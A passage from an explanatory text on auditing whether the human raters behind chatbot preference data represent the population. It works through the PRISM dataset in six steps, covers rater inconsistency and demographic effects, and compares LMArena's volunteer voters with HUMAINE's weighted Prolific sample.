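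*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer better evidence that groups agree. The researchers collected about 23,000 judgments from 550 raters, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom. For each personal dilemma, such as whether a manager should admit to a frightened team that he or she is frightened too, ten raters chose the better of two actions. The researchers then calculated how often each group chose the action that expressed a given trait.

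| Trait | England | US | Women | Men | Ages 18–34 | Ages 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| Emotion regulation | 50% | 46% | 47% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 41% | 43% | 47% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 43% | 41% | 42% | 42% | 43% | 41% |

These rates are very stable, but each is an average over hundreds of scenarios. Suppose 80% of younger raters and 20% of older ones favour the assertive action in a dispute with a boss, and the figures are reversed in a dispute with a parent. Both groups then average 50%, although they disagree strongly about both disputes. The study shows that neither country's raters are much more empathetic or impulsive overall, but it can't rule out large differences on the particular dilemmas that a reward model is trained on.

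### Raters who contradict themselves

Weighting a pool of raters by age or ethnicity assumes that each rater has an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters do not. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have never thought about, and may answer differently a few months later. In PRISM, the dataset examined in the next case, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

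Most of the paper's evidence about harm comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which American raters scored requests for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they judged to differ only in wording. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. However, only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and three pairs are a small basis for estimating a general rate.

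For their best-known result, the researchers measured how consistently each rater scored similar requests. They grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in a rater's scores within each theme by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater scored requests on one theme no more alike than requests chosen at random. Raters below the median ratio, the more consistent half, scored requests 13 points more harmful on average than those above it. According to the paper, filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests.

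According to the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took the majority verdict, first from the whole pool and then from each half of it. Compared with the whole pool, the verdict changed for 17 requests when they used only the consistent half and for 11 when they used only the inconsistent half. The total, 28, is 18.6% of about 150, so the headline figure appears to combine both comparisons. If so, removing inconsistent raters reversed the verdict for about 11% of requests. That is still a lot, but it involved discarding half the pool, and a five-rater verdict can change by chance when opinion is closely divided.

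Careful raters may also have high ratios. Someone who gives 10 to a worried question about the risks of self-harm and 95 to a request for methods is making a sensible distinction, but those scores vary widely within one theme. The raters with high ratios were more lenient, so removing them is outcome-dependent selection, as with OpenAI's agreement test, and would make the resulting model stricter whether or not they had real opinions.

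Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. They found that age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics predicted almost none of the differences in inconsistency. In their model, the theme of the request accounted for about half the variance in the ratio, while stable differences between raters accounted for about a tenth. It would therefore make more sense to look for topics on which many people lack a settled view than for bad raters.

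A cheaper and fairer check is to show raters some items twice. The paper suggests repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between. In its example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. An auditor could then directly estimate how much of the variance comes from raters answering the same item differently on different occasions, and see whether a close majority reflects firm opinions or guesses.

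### When working conditions change the rater

Occasional lapses partly cancel out across many raters, but a change that affects all of them in the same direction does not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that such a change could occur when people spend weeks reading about abuse or suicide under pressure to work quickly. They may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort over answers that offer advice. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

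If a fraction f of the judgments comes from raters in an altered state, and that state changes the chance of choosing answer A by δ, the measured share choosing A changes by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a true share of 49% is measured as 52%. Recruiting a perfectly representative demographic pool would not prevent this, since the state could affect every group equally.

Shared conditions also make a pool of raters less informative than the same number of independent raters. If raters fall into clusters of n people, and judgments within each cluster have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the number of raters divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The paper's example has 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, such as teams at one vendor, with a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 20.9, so the pool is equivalent to about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation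 for preference data, and 0.1 is only an illustration.

To test the hypothesis, an auditor would need rater identifiers, timestamps and a record of how much distressing material each rater had recently seen. If judgments drift during a session after accounting for topic and changes in the instructions, that would support the hypothesis. DICES-350 would allow a first attempt. It records who made each judgment and when, and its raters each judged 350 mostly unpleasant conversations, spending a median of about two minutes on each, or nearly 12 hours in all.

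### Which questions divide groups

The strongest evidence of effect modification concerns material about a group's own history or treatment. Homan and colleagues summarize a study by Maarten Sap and colleagues in which raters' demographics were related to how often they flagged anti-Black posts but much less to how they judged vulgar ones. Orlikowski and colleagues cite similar research in which LGBTQ raters found attacks on LGBTQ people more toxic than other raters did. The lynching example fits this pattern. A pool with few members of the group under discussion is therefore likely to judge such material differently, even if its average strictness looks normal.

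In the DICES model, raters' general thresholds for calling something unsafe also differ, especially by age and for some ethnic groups. These differences matter most for borderline conversations. The HUMAINE study found that people's rankings of whole chatbots also differ by age. Gender alone is a poorer guide to people's judgments. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite earlier work on sentiment judgments of text in which racial groups disagreed systematically but men and women did not. Orlikowski and colleagues cite another study that found no significant gender differences on four tasks.

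None of these studies tested questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a sum is correct. An auditor who can collect only a few hundred extra judgments should seek them on disputed material about the groups missing from the pool, and on safety questions where the majority among existing raters is narrow.

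## PRISM: a full audit of one preference dataset

PRISM links each rater's background to the scores that person gave competing answers. OpenAI could not link its survey of raters to their rankings, and DICES recorded judgments of single answers. A team led from the University of Oxford collected PRISM in late 2023. The records are public, so an outsider can audit the dataset from start to finish.

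### How the researchers recruited 1,500 people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 adults for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Raters had to be fluent in English, live in the country where they were born, and use a laptop or desktop computer. They earned £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes. The researchers estimate that paying all the raters cost £14,850, far less than the half a million dollars Lambert gives for a commercial contract.

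For the United States and the United Kingdom, the team used Prolific's census-matched samples, which fill quotas for age, ethnicity and gender. The target was 300 people per country, but the samples grew to 386 and 341 because cyberattacks interrupted some sessions, Prolific gave those places to other people, and the original raters then came back to finish. Prolific also reassigns places that fill slowly, such as those for people over 65. Elsewhere, the team ran 31 smaller studies with at most 100 places each, so that countries with many Prolific members would not dominate the sample.

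Each rater first answered a survey about their background, their experience with chatbots and the qualities they wanted in one. Most (1,396) went on to the second stage, where the researchers asked for six conversations: two on any subject, two about the rater's values, and two about something controversial where the rater lived. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. The rater scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and continued with the highest-scoring model. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers. Unlike OpenAI's raters, they received no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

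### Different people ask different questions

PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, whereas the raters in DICES judged conversations that other people had written. A change in who takes part in PRISM can therefore also change what the model learns about.

Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether raters' traits predicted the topics they chose. About 11% of the associations were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people asked more about elections and travel, and raters born in the United States asked about abortion more than those from any other region. The groups still overlapped a lot. For example, one cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven irreligious people.

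### Which model wins

The second study took 1,246 raters who had held equal numbers of the three kinds of conversation and ranked the 21 models by how often these raters preferred their answers. The ranking changed with the raters' region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, one of Meta's small Llama models was seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa.

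The regional shifts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a seven-place fall could easily be due to chance. The pool has only 60 people born in Asia outside the Middle East, and a group of that size supplies about eight comparisons for each pair of models. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 raters at random from the whole pool, the top ten models came out nearly level.

Raters' choices also depended on style. In a regression that held other features equal, longer answers scored higher and refusals scored about nine points lower. The regression is better evidence about refusals than PRISM's other figure, that raters chose an answer that wasn't a refusal 73% of the time when at least one model refused. If one answer in four is a refusal, someone choosing at random will avoid it 75% of the time.

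### Who picks the model, and who has to live with it

The third study bears most directly on missing raters. Ideally, researchers would train one chatbot on feedback from, say, 100 American men, and then measure how much American women liked it. That was beyond the project's scope, so Kirk and colleagues had small groups "choose" among the 21 existing models:

1. Draw a group of raters at random from the US sample.
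2. Average their scores for each model and select the model with the highest average.
3. Measure how well that model suits a larger population, by its average score and by how often people chose it when it was among the answers they saw.
4. Repeat with many random groups, and compare the results for different ways of drawing them.

Four of the seven sampling methods drew representative groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. The other three drew 100 people who were all men, all White, or all aged 45 or over. The researchers measured how satisfied four populations were with each choice: the whole US sample, people who weren't men, people who weren't White, and people under 45.

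Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. All-male groups picked models that suited the US sample as a whole less well than those picked by mixed groups of the same size, and restricting a group to one demographic tended to hurt the people left out. However, groups of 100 White people picked models with higher average scores across the whole population than representative groups did, while people who weren't White were worse off. An auditor who measured only average satisfaction would have recommended the all-White group.

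Even the most popular model won only 45% of the American conversations in which it appeared, usually against three others.

The UK sample gave similar results, but the study probably exaggerates the harm to excluded groups, because the researchers drew the choosing groups from the same raters whose satisfaction they then measured. A representative group of 100 includes many women, so the model it picks will partly reflect scores from those women that were high by chance. This raises women's measured satisfaction with that model, but not with a model picked by 100 men. Measuring satisfaction only among raters who had no part in the choice would remove this problem.

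Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that the design can't separate different preferences from different conversations. If men and women talk about different things, each group may simply pick the model that handles its own topics best.

### Step 1: name the target population

The same pool can represent one population fairly well and another very badly. This audit therefore runs twice, first for adults in the United States and then for adults worldwide.

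A target population must also be defined for a specific date. PRISM's raters judged the models of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared, and 10% of them were not familiar with language models at all. Both targets here are therefore the populations of late 2023. Applying the results to people in 2026 would mean transporting them to a population for whom chatbots have become part of ordinary life.

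### Step 2: draw the funnel

| Stage | United States | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Adults (approximate) | 258 million | 5.7 billion |
| Prolific members fluent in English | 38,114 | 111,572 |
| Those living in their country of birth | 36,205 | 100,585 |
| Recruited | 386 | 1,500 |
| Held at least one conversation | Not published | 1,396 |
| Equal numbers of each kind of conversation | 297 | 1,246 |
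| Rebalanced to match the census | 230 | No equivalent |

The first two stages lose almost everyone. Prolific's eligible members amounted to about one in 7,100 American adults and one in 57,000 adults worldwide. Prolific now advertises more than 200,000 members who have passed identity checks, still a tiny fraction of either population. PRISM's tables don't break down eligible members by age or education, so an auditor can't calculate how much each group shrinks at that stage.

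The American sample loses another 40% between recruitment and the final subset. The researchers removed some people because they had held uneven numbers of conversations, and others to bring the sample closer to the census. Matching the census also meant dropping everyone who reported a non-binary gender, because the census figures have no such category.

### Step 3: compare each group's share with its share of the target

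The published demographic tables cover all 1,500 raters and don't show the Americans separately. But Kirk and colleagues report that, after rebalancing, the American sample was within about seven percentage points of the census for every group they compared. White people were still overrepresented, while a combined category consisting mostly of Hispanic people was underrepresented. Suppose, for illustration, that this category makes up 18% of American adults but only 11% of the sample, a gap of the full seven points. Its participation-to-prevalence ratio would be 0.11/0.18, or 0.61. That would be below the 0.8 that heart researchers accept but above the ratio for women in the statin trial.

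The tables of where raters live are complete for the world. The population shares below are approximate and are for adults, and the calculation leaves out one rater who didn't give a country.

| Region | Raters | Share of pool | Share of world's adults | Ratio | Where the raters live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, including the Middle East | 79 | 5.3% | 61% | 0.09 | Israel 61, Japan 11, South Korea 7 |
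| Africa | 88 | 5.9% | 14% | 0.42 | South Africa 86, Lesotho 1, Tanzania 1 |
| Europe | 610 | 40.7% | 11% | 3.7 | UK 340, 23 other countries 270 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 133 | 8.9% | 8% | 1.1 | Mexico 67, Chile 65, Uruguay 1 |
| Northern America | 440 | 29.4% | 5% | 5.9 | US 386, Canada 54 |
| Oceania | 149 | 9.9% | 0.6% | 17 | New Zealand 77, Australia 72 |

PRISM's rater pool is equally lopsided by religion. Muslims are roughly a quarter of the world's people but 2.1% of the pool (31 raters), a ratio of about 0.08. Hindus are about 15% of the world's people, but only five raters are Hindu.

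These ratios depend on how the researchers grouped the raters. Raters described their ethnicity and religion in their own words, giving 264 different answers for ethnicity and 137 for religion. The team first tried sorting the answers with GPT-4 Turbo, but it made mistakes such as classifying "american" as White, so two researchers checked the labels by hand.

### Step 4: check overlap

A group can be missing from a sample by chance or because its members could never have joined. When the researchers rebalanced the American sample, it contained no Asian women aged 45 to 54. They were missing by chance, since such women could have joined and some would have in a larger sample. An auditor can reasonably merge that group with neighboring ones, or use an outcome model to estimate its preferences from those of Asian women of other ages and non-Asian women of the same age.

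Other gaps come from the entry rules. The requirement to live in one's country of birth was meant to prevent a sample full of expatriates, but in the United States it bars immigrants, who are about one adult in six. Even so, 386 PRISM raters live in the United States and only 338 were born there, so at least 48 of the residents were born elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues kept them, which leaves some overlap for immigrants who are fluent in English. There is no overlap for Americans who speak little English or have no computer.

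Overlap fails on a much larger scale for the world as a whole, because about four fifths of the world's adults live in countries where PRISM has no raters, including India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Recruiting more people through the same studies would not have helped, because the researchers' list of countries where Prolific had even one fluent English speaker includes none of these countries. Every eligible member in Africa was in South Africa.

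The headline figure of 75 birth countries can hide this. PRISM includes 19 raters born in Nigeria, nine in India and four in China, and none of them lives in their birth country. Emigrants who work online in English are a poor basis for estimating the preferences of people who live in those countries.

### Step 5: weight the raters and report the effective sample size

The researchers rebalanced their American sample by removing participants, which is a crude form of weighting that gives each person a weight of one or zero. Weighting everyone to reach the same mix of groups is always at least as precise, because it uses the judgments that removal discards.

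The illustrative shortage of Hispanic raters costs little to correct. With 25 people standing for 18% of the population and 205 standing for the other 82%, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.18^2}{25} + \dfrac{0.82^2}{205}} \approx 219,$$

compared with 230 before weighting. For a question on which people split evenly, the margin of error is about seven points.

Applying the same formula to the six world regions gives an effective sample size of about 200 and again a margin of error of about seven points. An auditor who reported only this number would conclude that PRISM represents the world almost as precisely as it represents the United States.

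The number is misleading because the formula assumes that each region's raters represent everyone in the region. The 79 raters in Asia carry 61% of the weight, and 61 of them live in Israel. Nearly half of this "world" estimate would come from people in Israel, which has about 0.1% of the world's adults. The effective sample size depends only on how unequal the weights are, so it doesn't measure whether the heavily weighted raters represent their regions.

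Large weights also magnify mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a rater gave the same model's identical answers to the same prompt scores between 15 and 90 points apart. They looked for inconsistent pairs and don't report how many repeated answers received similar scores, so the figure isn't an error rate. Under the regional weights, a careless score from a rater in Israel would count nearly 70 times as much as one from a rater in the United States.

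### Step 6: ask what it would take to change the result

The last step is to test a result, in this case the finding that no model won a majority of the American conversations in which it appeared. The top model won 45%. The first possible problem is chance. Each rater saw about 14 of the 21 models, so around 150 of the 230 Americans would have seen the top model, and the margin of error could be as much as eight points, enough to put its true rate above 50%. But the highest of 21 figures tends to be an overestimate, so the true rate is more likely to be below 45% than above it.

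Correcting for a trait that the weights ignore would lift the model to 50% only if the gap between the trait's share of the sample and of the population, times the gap in preference between people with and without the trait, reached five points. For example, if the sample's share of conservatives were 10 points too low, conservatives would have to choose the model 50 points more often than everyone else. That seems implausible for a preference between whole chatbots, though it could happen on a single prompt about abortion.

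Last come the people with no chance of joining. Let u be their share of the target population, p the rate at which the people covered by the sample choose the model, and q the unknown rate among those who aren't. The true rate is

$$(1-u)\,p + u\,q.$$

Since q must lie between 0 and 1, this sets limits on the answer without any assumption about what the missing people think. The illustrative table below assumes that 20% of American adults could not have taken part, and that the American figure of 45% also applies to the covered part of the world.

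| | US adults | Adults worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Share with no chance of joining (u) | 20% | 80% |
| Rate among people covered (p) | 45% | 45% |
| Lowest and highest possible true rate | 36% to 56% | 9% to 89% |
| Rate among the missing (q) that would give a majority | 70% | 51% |

In the United States, the model would win a majority only if the missing people chose it at least 25 percentage points more often than everyone else. Worldwide, a six-point difference would be enough, and the share of people who would choose the model could be anywhere from almost none to almost all. The 80% figure understates how many people are missing, because it counts only people in countries without raters and leaves out those in other countries who don't speak English or have no computer.

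PRISM's American sample is a reasonable rough guide to the average preferences of American adults who use computers and speak English, provided the margin is wide. It's too small to support many conclusions about minorities within that population. For adults worldwide, the auditor should stop at Step 4 and not publish a weighted figure. The full sample supports, at most, a description of English-speaking Prolific members in 37 countries.

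### People whom no weight can bring back

Nobody in PRISM can represent people who speak no English, because every rater had to read English instructions and almost all wrote in English. Only 49 of the 1,500 raters described their English as intermediate or basic. Giving those 49 more weight would increase the influence of people who can already use an English-language website, and they may have little in common with a farmer who speaks only Amharic.

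People without internet access are missing for a similar reason, and so are those who go online only by phone, since the task didn't work on mobile devices. Phone-only users may well use chatbots every day, which would make them part of the population that a developer most wants to satisfy.

To take part in PRISM, people needed a Prolific account as well as the right language and equipment. Where Prolific accepts members, people who never joined might resemble those who did, and an auditor could argue that members can represent them. That argument would need evidence from outside Prolific, such as judgments of the same answers by a few hundred people recruited by post or telephone. An auditor can't make this argument where Prolific has no members. Reaching people excluded by language, equipment or country requires other languages, other devices and local recruiters, which cost more than reweighting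 the existing data.

### Questions the survey never asked

PRISM's survey covers age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. It has no questions about political views, income, disability or sexual orientation. Kirk and colleagues say future samples should control for politics and income, among other characteristics. Politics is the most serious gap because the researchers asked for conversations about controversial subjects. It would also be one of the easiest to fill, because Prolific sells samples matched to the political affiliations of American and British adults.

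Later work gives some reason to think extra questions would change little. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tried to predict which answers PRISM's raters would choose in conversations held back from the analysis. Personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what raters in general like improved it by 1.11. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the original raters two years later to try chatbots trained on PRISM. The raters preferred a chatbot trained on everyone's pooled choices to an ordinary one, but adapting it to each person's choices brought only a marginal further gain.

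This is mildly reassuring about skews within the pool, but much less so about people outside it, because everyone in both studies had passed through the same selection process, and the *PRISM-X* raters had also agreed to come back. The median rater in PRISM held six conversations, which Chen and colleagues found too few to estimate an individual's tastes well. As the DICES example showed, a trait can explain 1% of the variation between judgments and still determine which side has the majority.

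Before the conversations, raters had marked how important they thought qualities such as creativity and factual accuracy were. Chen and colleagues also found that these stated priorities didn't predict how much weight a rater gave to an answer's length. But people who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback rewarded length less, even in other conversations. An auditor looking for hidden differences between raters would learn more from a few specific questions about real answers than from a list of abstract values.

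### Whether recording all this puts raters at risk

An audit like this one requires personal information about the raters, and some people will reasonably object to collecting it from low-paid online workers. PRISM's conversations cover abortion, religion, disputes at work and intimate relationships. A record that links a person's views on these topics to their age, faith and country could embarrass or endanger them.

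Kirk and colleagues took more privacy precautions than most. They replaced Prolific's identifiers with new ones, obtained consent to public release, and let raters answer "prefer not to say" to any demographic question. Raters had 14 days to withdraw their data, and the team promised to handle later removal requests. The terms of use forbid attempts to identify anyone. Software searched the text for phone numbers and email addresses and flagged 167 passages written by raters. The researchers read these passages and found no personal details, but they warn that a risk of identification remains.

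They are right to, because someone can be identifiable without giving a name or a phone number. PRISM has one rater living in Iceland, where Prolific had 11 members who met the entry rules. Anyone who knows those members could probably work out which one it was from age, gender and marital status. During recruitment, the researchers decided against balancing some small countries by gender because doing so would have compromised privacy.

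Deleting the demographic columns would not make the records anonymous either. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used PRISM's conversations because people's wording carries traces of who they are. A reward model can pick up such traces too. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on PRISM and a second dataset without the raters' demographic details. In PRISM, raters' traits were only modestly related to what the models memorized. In the second dataset, the models seemed to have memorized choices typical of the less educated raters, most of whom the researchers had recruited in a separate wave.

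The objection is therefore much stronger against publishing individual records than against collecting the information. Every calculation in the six steps used counts of people or the share of a group that made a choice. A developer could keep the individual records under restricted access, let an outside auditor analyze them there, and publish only tables in which each group is large enough to hide any one member. Some questions may still be too dangerous to ask. In a country where homosexuality is a crime, a list of gay raters puts them at risk however carefully the company stores it, so an auditor should accept the missing data and test for the gap as in Step 6.

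Merging small groups can hide the ones that the audit is meant to find, since those are often the smallest. A table that combines Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists into "other religions" protects the privacy of PRISM's five Hindus, but it also hides how few there are. The developer can avoid this by listing such a group separately as "fewer than ten" and leaving out how its members voted.

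## LMArena and HUMAINE: volunteers compared with a recruited sample

PRISM's raters answered a survey about themselves before they scored anything. LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, has collected far more judgments than PRISM, but it accepts votes from anyone who visits and publishes almost nothing about who they are. HUMAINE, a newer project, ranks chatbots in a similar way but records its raters' age, ethnicity and politics. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) presented it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* as a remedy for LMArena's unrepresentative voters.

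### How LMArena collects votes, and who uses them

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, now called Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the voting process in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and then learns which models they were. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to give each chatbot, rather than each answer, a score.

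AI companies quote the resulting leaderboard when they launch new models. Arena's *How It Works* page says the company also shares some of its visitors' feedback to help developers build better models "for people like you". LMArena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows developers to use visitors' prompts and votes to improve their products. An LMArena blog post said users' preferences had already changed how developers train models, but didn't say which models or by how much. A skew among the voters could therefore affect both which chatbot ranks highest and how future models behave.

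### What LMArena has published about its voters

By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English. A company press release from January 2026, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, reported 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. Later that year, *$100M in eight months*, by chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported more than 10 million monthly visitors, 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Some parts of the site don't offer a vote, so this isn't a response rate, but the people who vote may well differ from those who only chat.

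The company has also released samples of its data. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analyzed 241,768 comparisons from the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025. About 53% were in English. Technical questions were heavily overrepresented. In the 2025 data, coding and mathematics accounted for 17% of the English comparisons, 3.4 times their 5% share of ChatGPT conversations that year.

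The released records contain the conversation, the two models and the vote, but not the voter's age, sex, education or occupation. The 2025 file also doesn't show which votes came from the same person. Its 135,634 comparisons came from 115,372 sessions, and one person could account for hundreds of those sessions. An auditor therefore can't calculate the effective sample size, the measure that showed WebGPT's reliance on five contractors.

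Descriptions of the voters as AI enthusiasts and technical people are mostly guesses. Chiang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they "anticipate" mainly hobbyists and researchers. Caoui describes the voters as researchers, engineers and early adopters, also without demographic data. Arena's *FAQ* lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and "everyday users", but gives no proportions.

The excess of coding questions supports the guess only weakly, because an office worker who wants free help with a spreadsheet may also ask for code. The voters may also have changed. In January 2026, LMArena reported that its community had grown more than 25-fold in a year, so the people who voted in 2024 are probably now a small minority.

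### Volunteering as self-referral

All of LMArena's voters refer themselves, like patients who hear about a trial and ask to join it instead of waiting for a doctor to invite them. Researchers expect these patients to differ from others, perhaps because they are better informed or more dissatisfied with their current treatment. UK Biobank's researchers could reweight their volunteers because they knew whom they had invited, but LMArena has no list of people who could have voted and didn't.

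LMArena's voters also have more freedom than patients in a clinical trial. They can vote as often as they like, so the most enthusiastic have the most influence. They choose the questions and can leave without voting if neither answer interests them. LMArena regards not paying voters as an advantage, because people then vote out of interest. That may make individual votes more careful, but it gives no reason to think the voters' preferences are typical.

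Chiang and colleagues checked the quality of the votes by asking graduate students at Berkeley to judge some of the same comparisons and look up the facts. The voters agreed with the students between 73% and 83% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. This is good evidence that most voters weren't clicking at random, but not much evidence about the wider public, because Berkeley graduate students aren't a sample of the public either.

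Post-stratification requires knowing which group each vote came from. Arena (2026) reweights its votes only to correct for showing some models more often than others. In its policy, Arena describes the resulting scores as unbiased, but they can be unbiased only as a summary of its own voters' preferences.

An analyst can still weight by anything the conversation reveals, such as its language or topic. Caoui reweighted the topics to match ChatGPT's when he estimated how much people gain from better models. The effect on a single win rate is likely to be small. If a chatbot wins 60% of technical comparisons and 50% of the others, it wins 51.7% under LMArena's 2025 mix of topics and 50.5% under ChatGPT's. Reweighting by topic does not correct the mix of people.

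LMArena probably overlaps much better with the world's chatbot users than PRISM did. It has visitors in 150 countries, including many who don't write in English, whereas PRISM had raters in 37 countries and required English. LMArena's privacy policy lists age and country of residence among the details the company may collect. Asking voters a few optional questions and storing the answers with their votes would make some weighting possible.

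### How HUMAINE recruited its raters

Petrova and her co-authors work for Prolific, the company that supplied PRISM's raters. They recruited 23,404 Prolific members in the United Kingdom and the United States to compare 28 models for £9 an hour. They recruited separately for each of 22 groups, or strata, with ten in the United States and twelve in the United Kingdom. Strata such as Americans aged 55 or over and Liberal Democrat supporters each covered one characteristic, so one person could belong to three.

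| | LMArena | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone who visits | Prolific members in the UK and US |
| Payment | None | £9 an hour |
| Size | More than 82 million votes | 23,404 people |
| Published traits of raters | None | Age, ethnicity, politics |
| Exchanges per conversation | 1.3 on average | At least 3, with a median of 6 |
| What the weights correct for | How often each model appears | Age, ethnicity and politics |

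Raters chose their own topic and sent each message to both models at once. They then picked the better model, or a tie, on four specific qualities and overall. Another AI model checked for lazy messages, such as single words, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings. They removed less than 1.6% of the sample this way, whereas Google removed 15% of raters from DICES-350.

### From choices to a ranking for the whole population

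HUMAINE's statistical model is an outcome model, like those in the HIV case. Pollsters use a version called multilevel regression with post-stratification.

The calculation begins by giving each chatbot i a baseline skill, θ_i. It then adds an adjustment for the rater's group on each of three characteristics:

$$\Delta u_i = u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_i^{\text{politics}}$$

If older people like a chatbot less than other people do, its age adjustment for them is negative. For a given rater, chatbot i's advantage over chatbot j is

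$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j).$$

Dividing by √3 keeps three adjustments together on roughly the same scale as one. The next step converts the advantage into probabilities. The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula has no place for a tie, so the researchers used an extension named after the statistician Roger Davidson:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \qquad P(j \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu$$

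The parameter ν sets how common ties are. With ν at 0.22, two evenly matched chatbots tie 10% of the time, about as often as HUMAINE's raters declared no overall winner.

The model is hierarchical because it estimates both each group's adjustment and how much groups differ in general. With 28 chatbots and 22 groups, some groups will appear to differ by chance, so the model shrinks each adjustment toward zero, and shrinks it more when there is less data. It keeps roughly τ²/(τ² + s²) of the raw adjustment, where τ is the typical size of real differences and s is the adjustment's standard error. If τ is 0.1 and a group's raw adjustment is 0.30, the model keeps half of it (0.15) when the standard error is 0.1, and a fifth (0.06) when the standard error is 0.2.

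The last step is post-stratification. For each chatbot, the researchers weight each group's adjustment by that group's share of the population, then add the weighted average to the chatbot's baseline skill. They then calculate the chatbot's expected total score from one contest against each of the other 27, counting a win as one point and a tie as half.

This example compares two invented chatbots and ignores ethnicity and politics. The first has a baseline advantage of 0.1 over the second. Before division by √3, the age adjustment adds 0.4 to that advantage among people under 35, changes nothing among those aged 35 to 54, and subtracts 0.4 among those aged 55 or over.

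| Raters | First chatbot wins | Tie | Second chatbot wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 60% | 9% | 31% |
| 35–54 | 50% | 10% | 41% |
| 55 and over | 39% | 10% | 51% |
| Population (30%, 30% and 40% in the three groups) | 48% | 10% | 42% |

The first chatbot ranks higher in the population overall, although the largest age group prefers the second. Post-stratification gives the correct population average but hides this disagreement, so the rankings for each group are at least as useful as the overall one.

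### Age and the ranking of real chatbots

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. DeepSeek's V3 was second, and three models from Mistral and xAI followed with overlapping scores. These were the leading models of mid-2025, and all have been superseded.

Petrova and colleagues measured how much each model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. The pattern is clearest for Mistral's Magistral Medium.

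| Magistral Medium's rank | Ages 18–34 | Ages 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 5th |
| United Kingdom | 2nd | 10th |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better as raters' age increased, and it ranked first among older people in both countries. Older raters also declared ties more often, 12.5% of the time compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

Ranks exaggerate small differences when many models are nearly tied, as they were in the lower part of this table. The paper also doesn't report how large a shift would arise by chance. Shuffling the raters' ages and refitting the model, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did with group labels in DICES, would estimate this. The contrast between age and the other two characteristics is more convincing than the 2.8 figure itself, because the strata were similar in size and therefore similarly noisy.

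HUMAINE is evidence that age groups prefer different chatbots, which would bias LMArena's ranking if its voters' ages are skewed. LMArena hasn't published its voters' ages. If 70% were under 35, 20% were in the middle group and 10% were older, the first chatbot in the invented example would win 56% of the votes on LMArena, compared with 48% if its voters matched the population.

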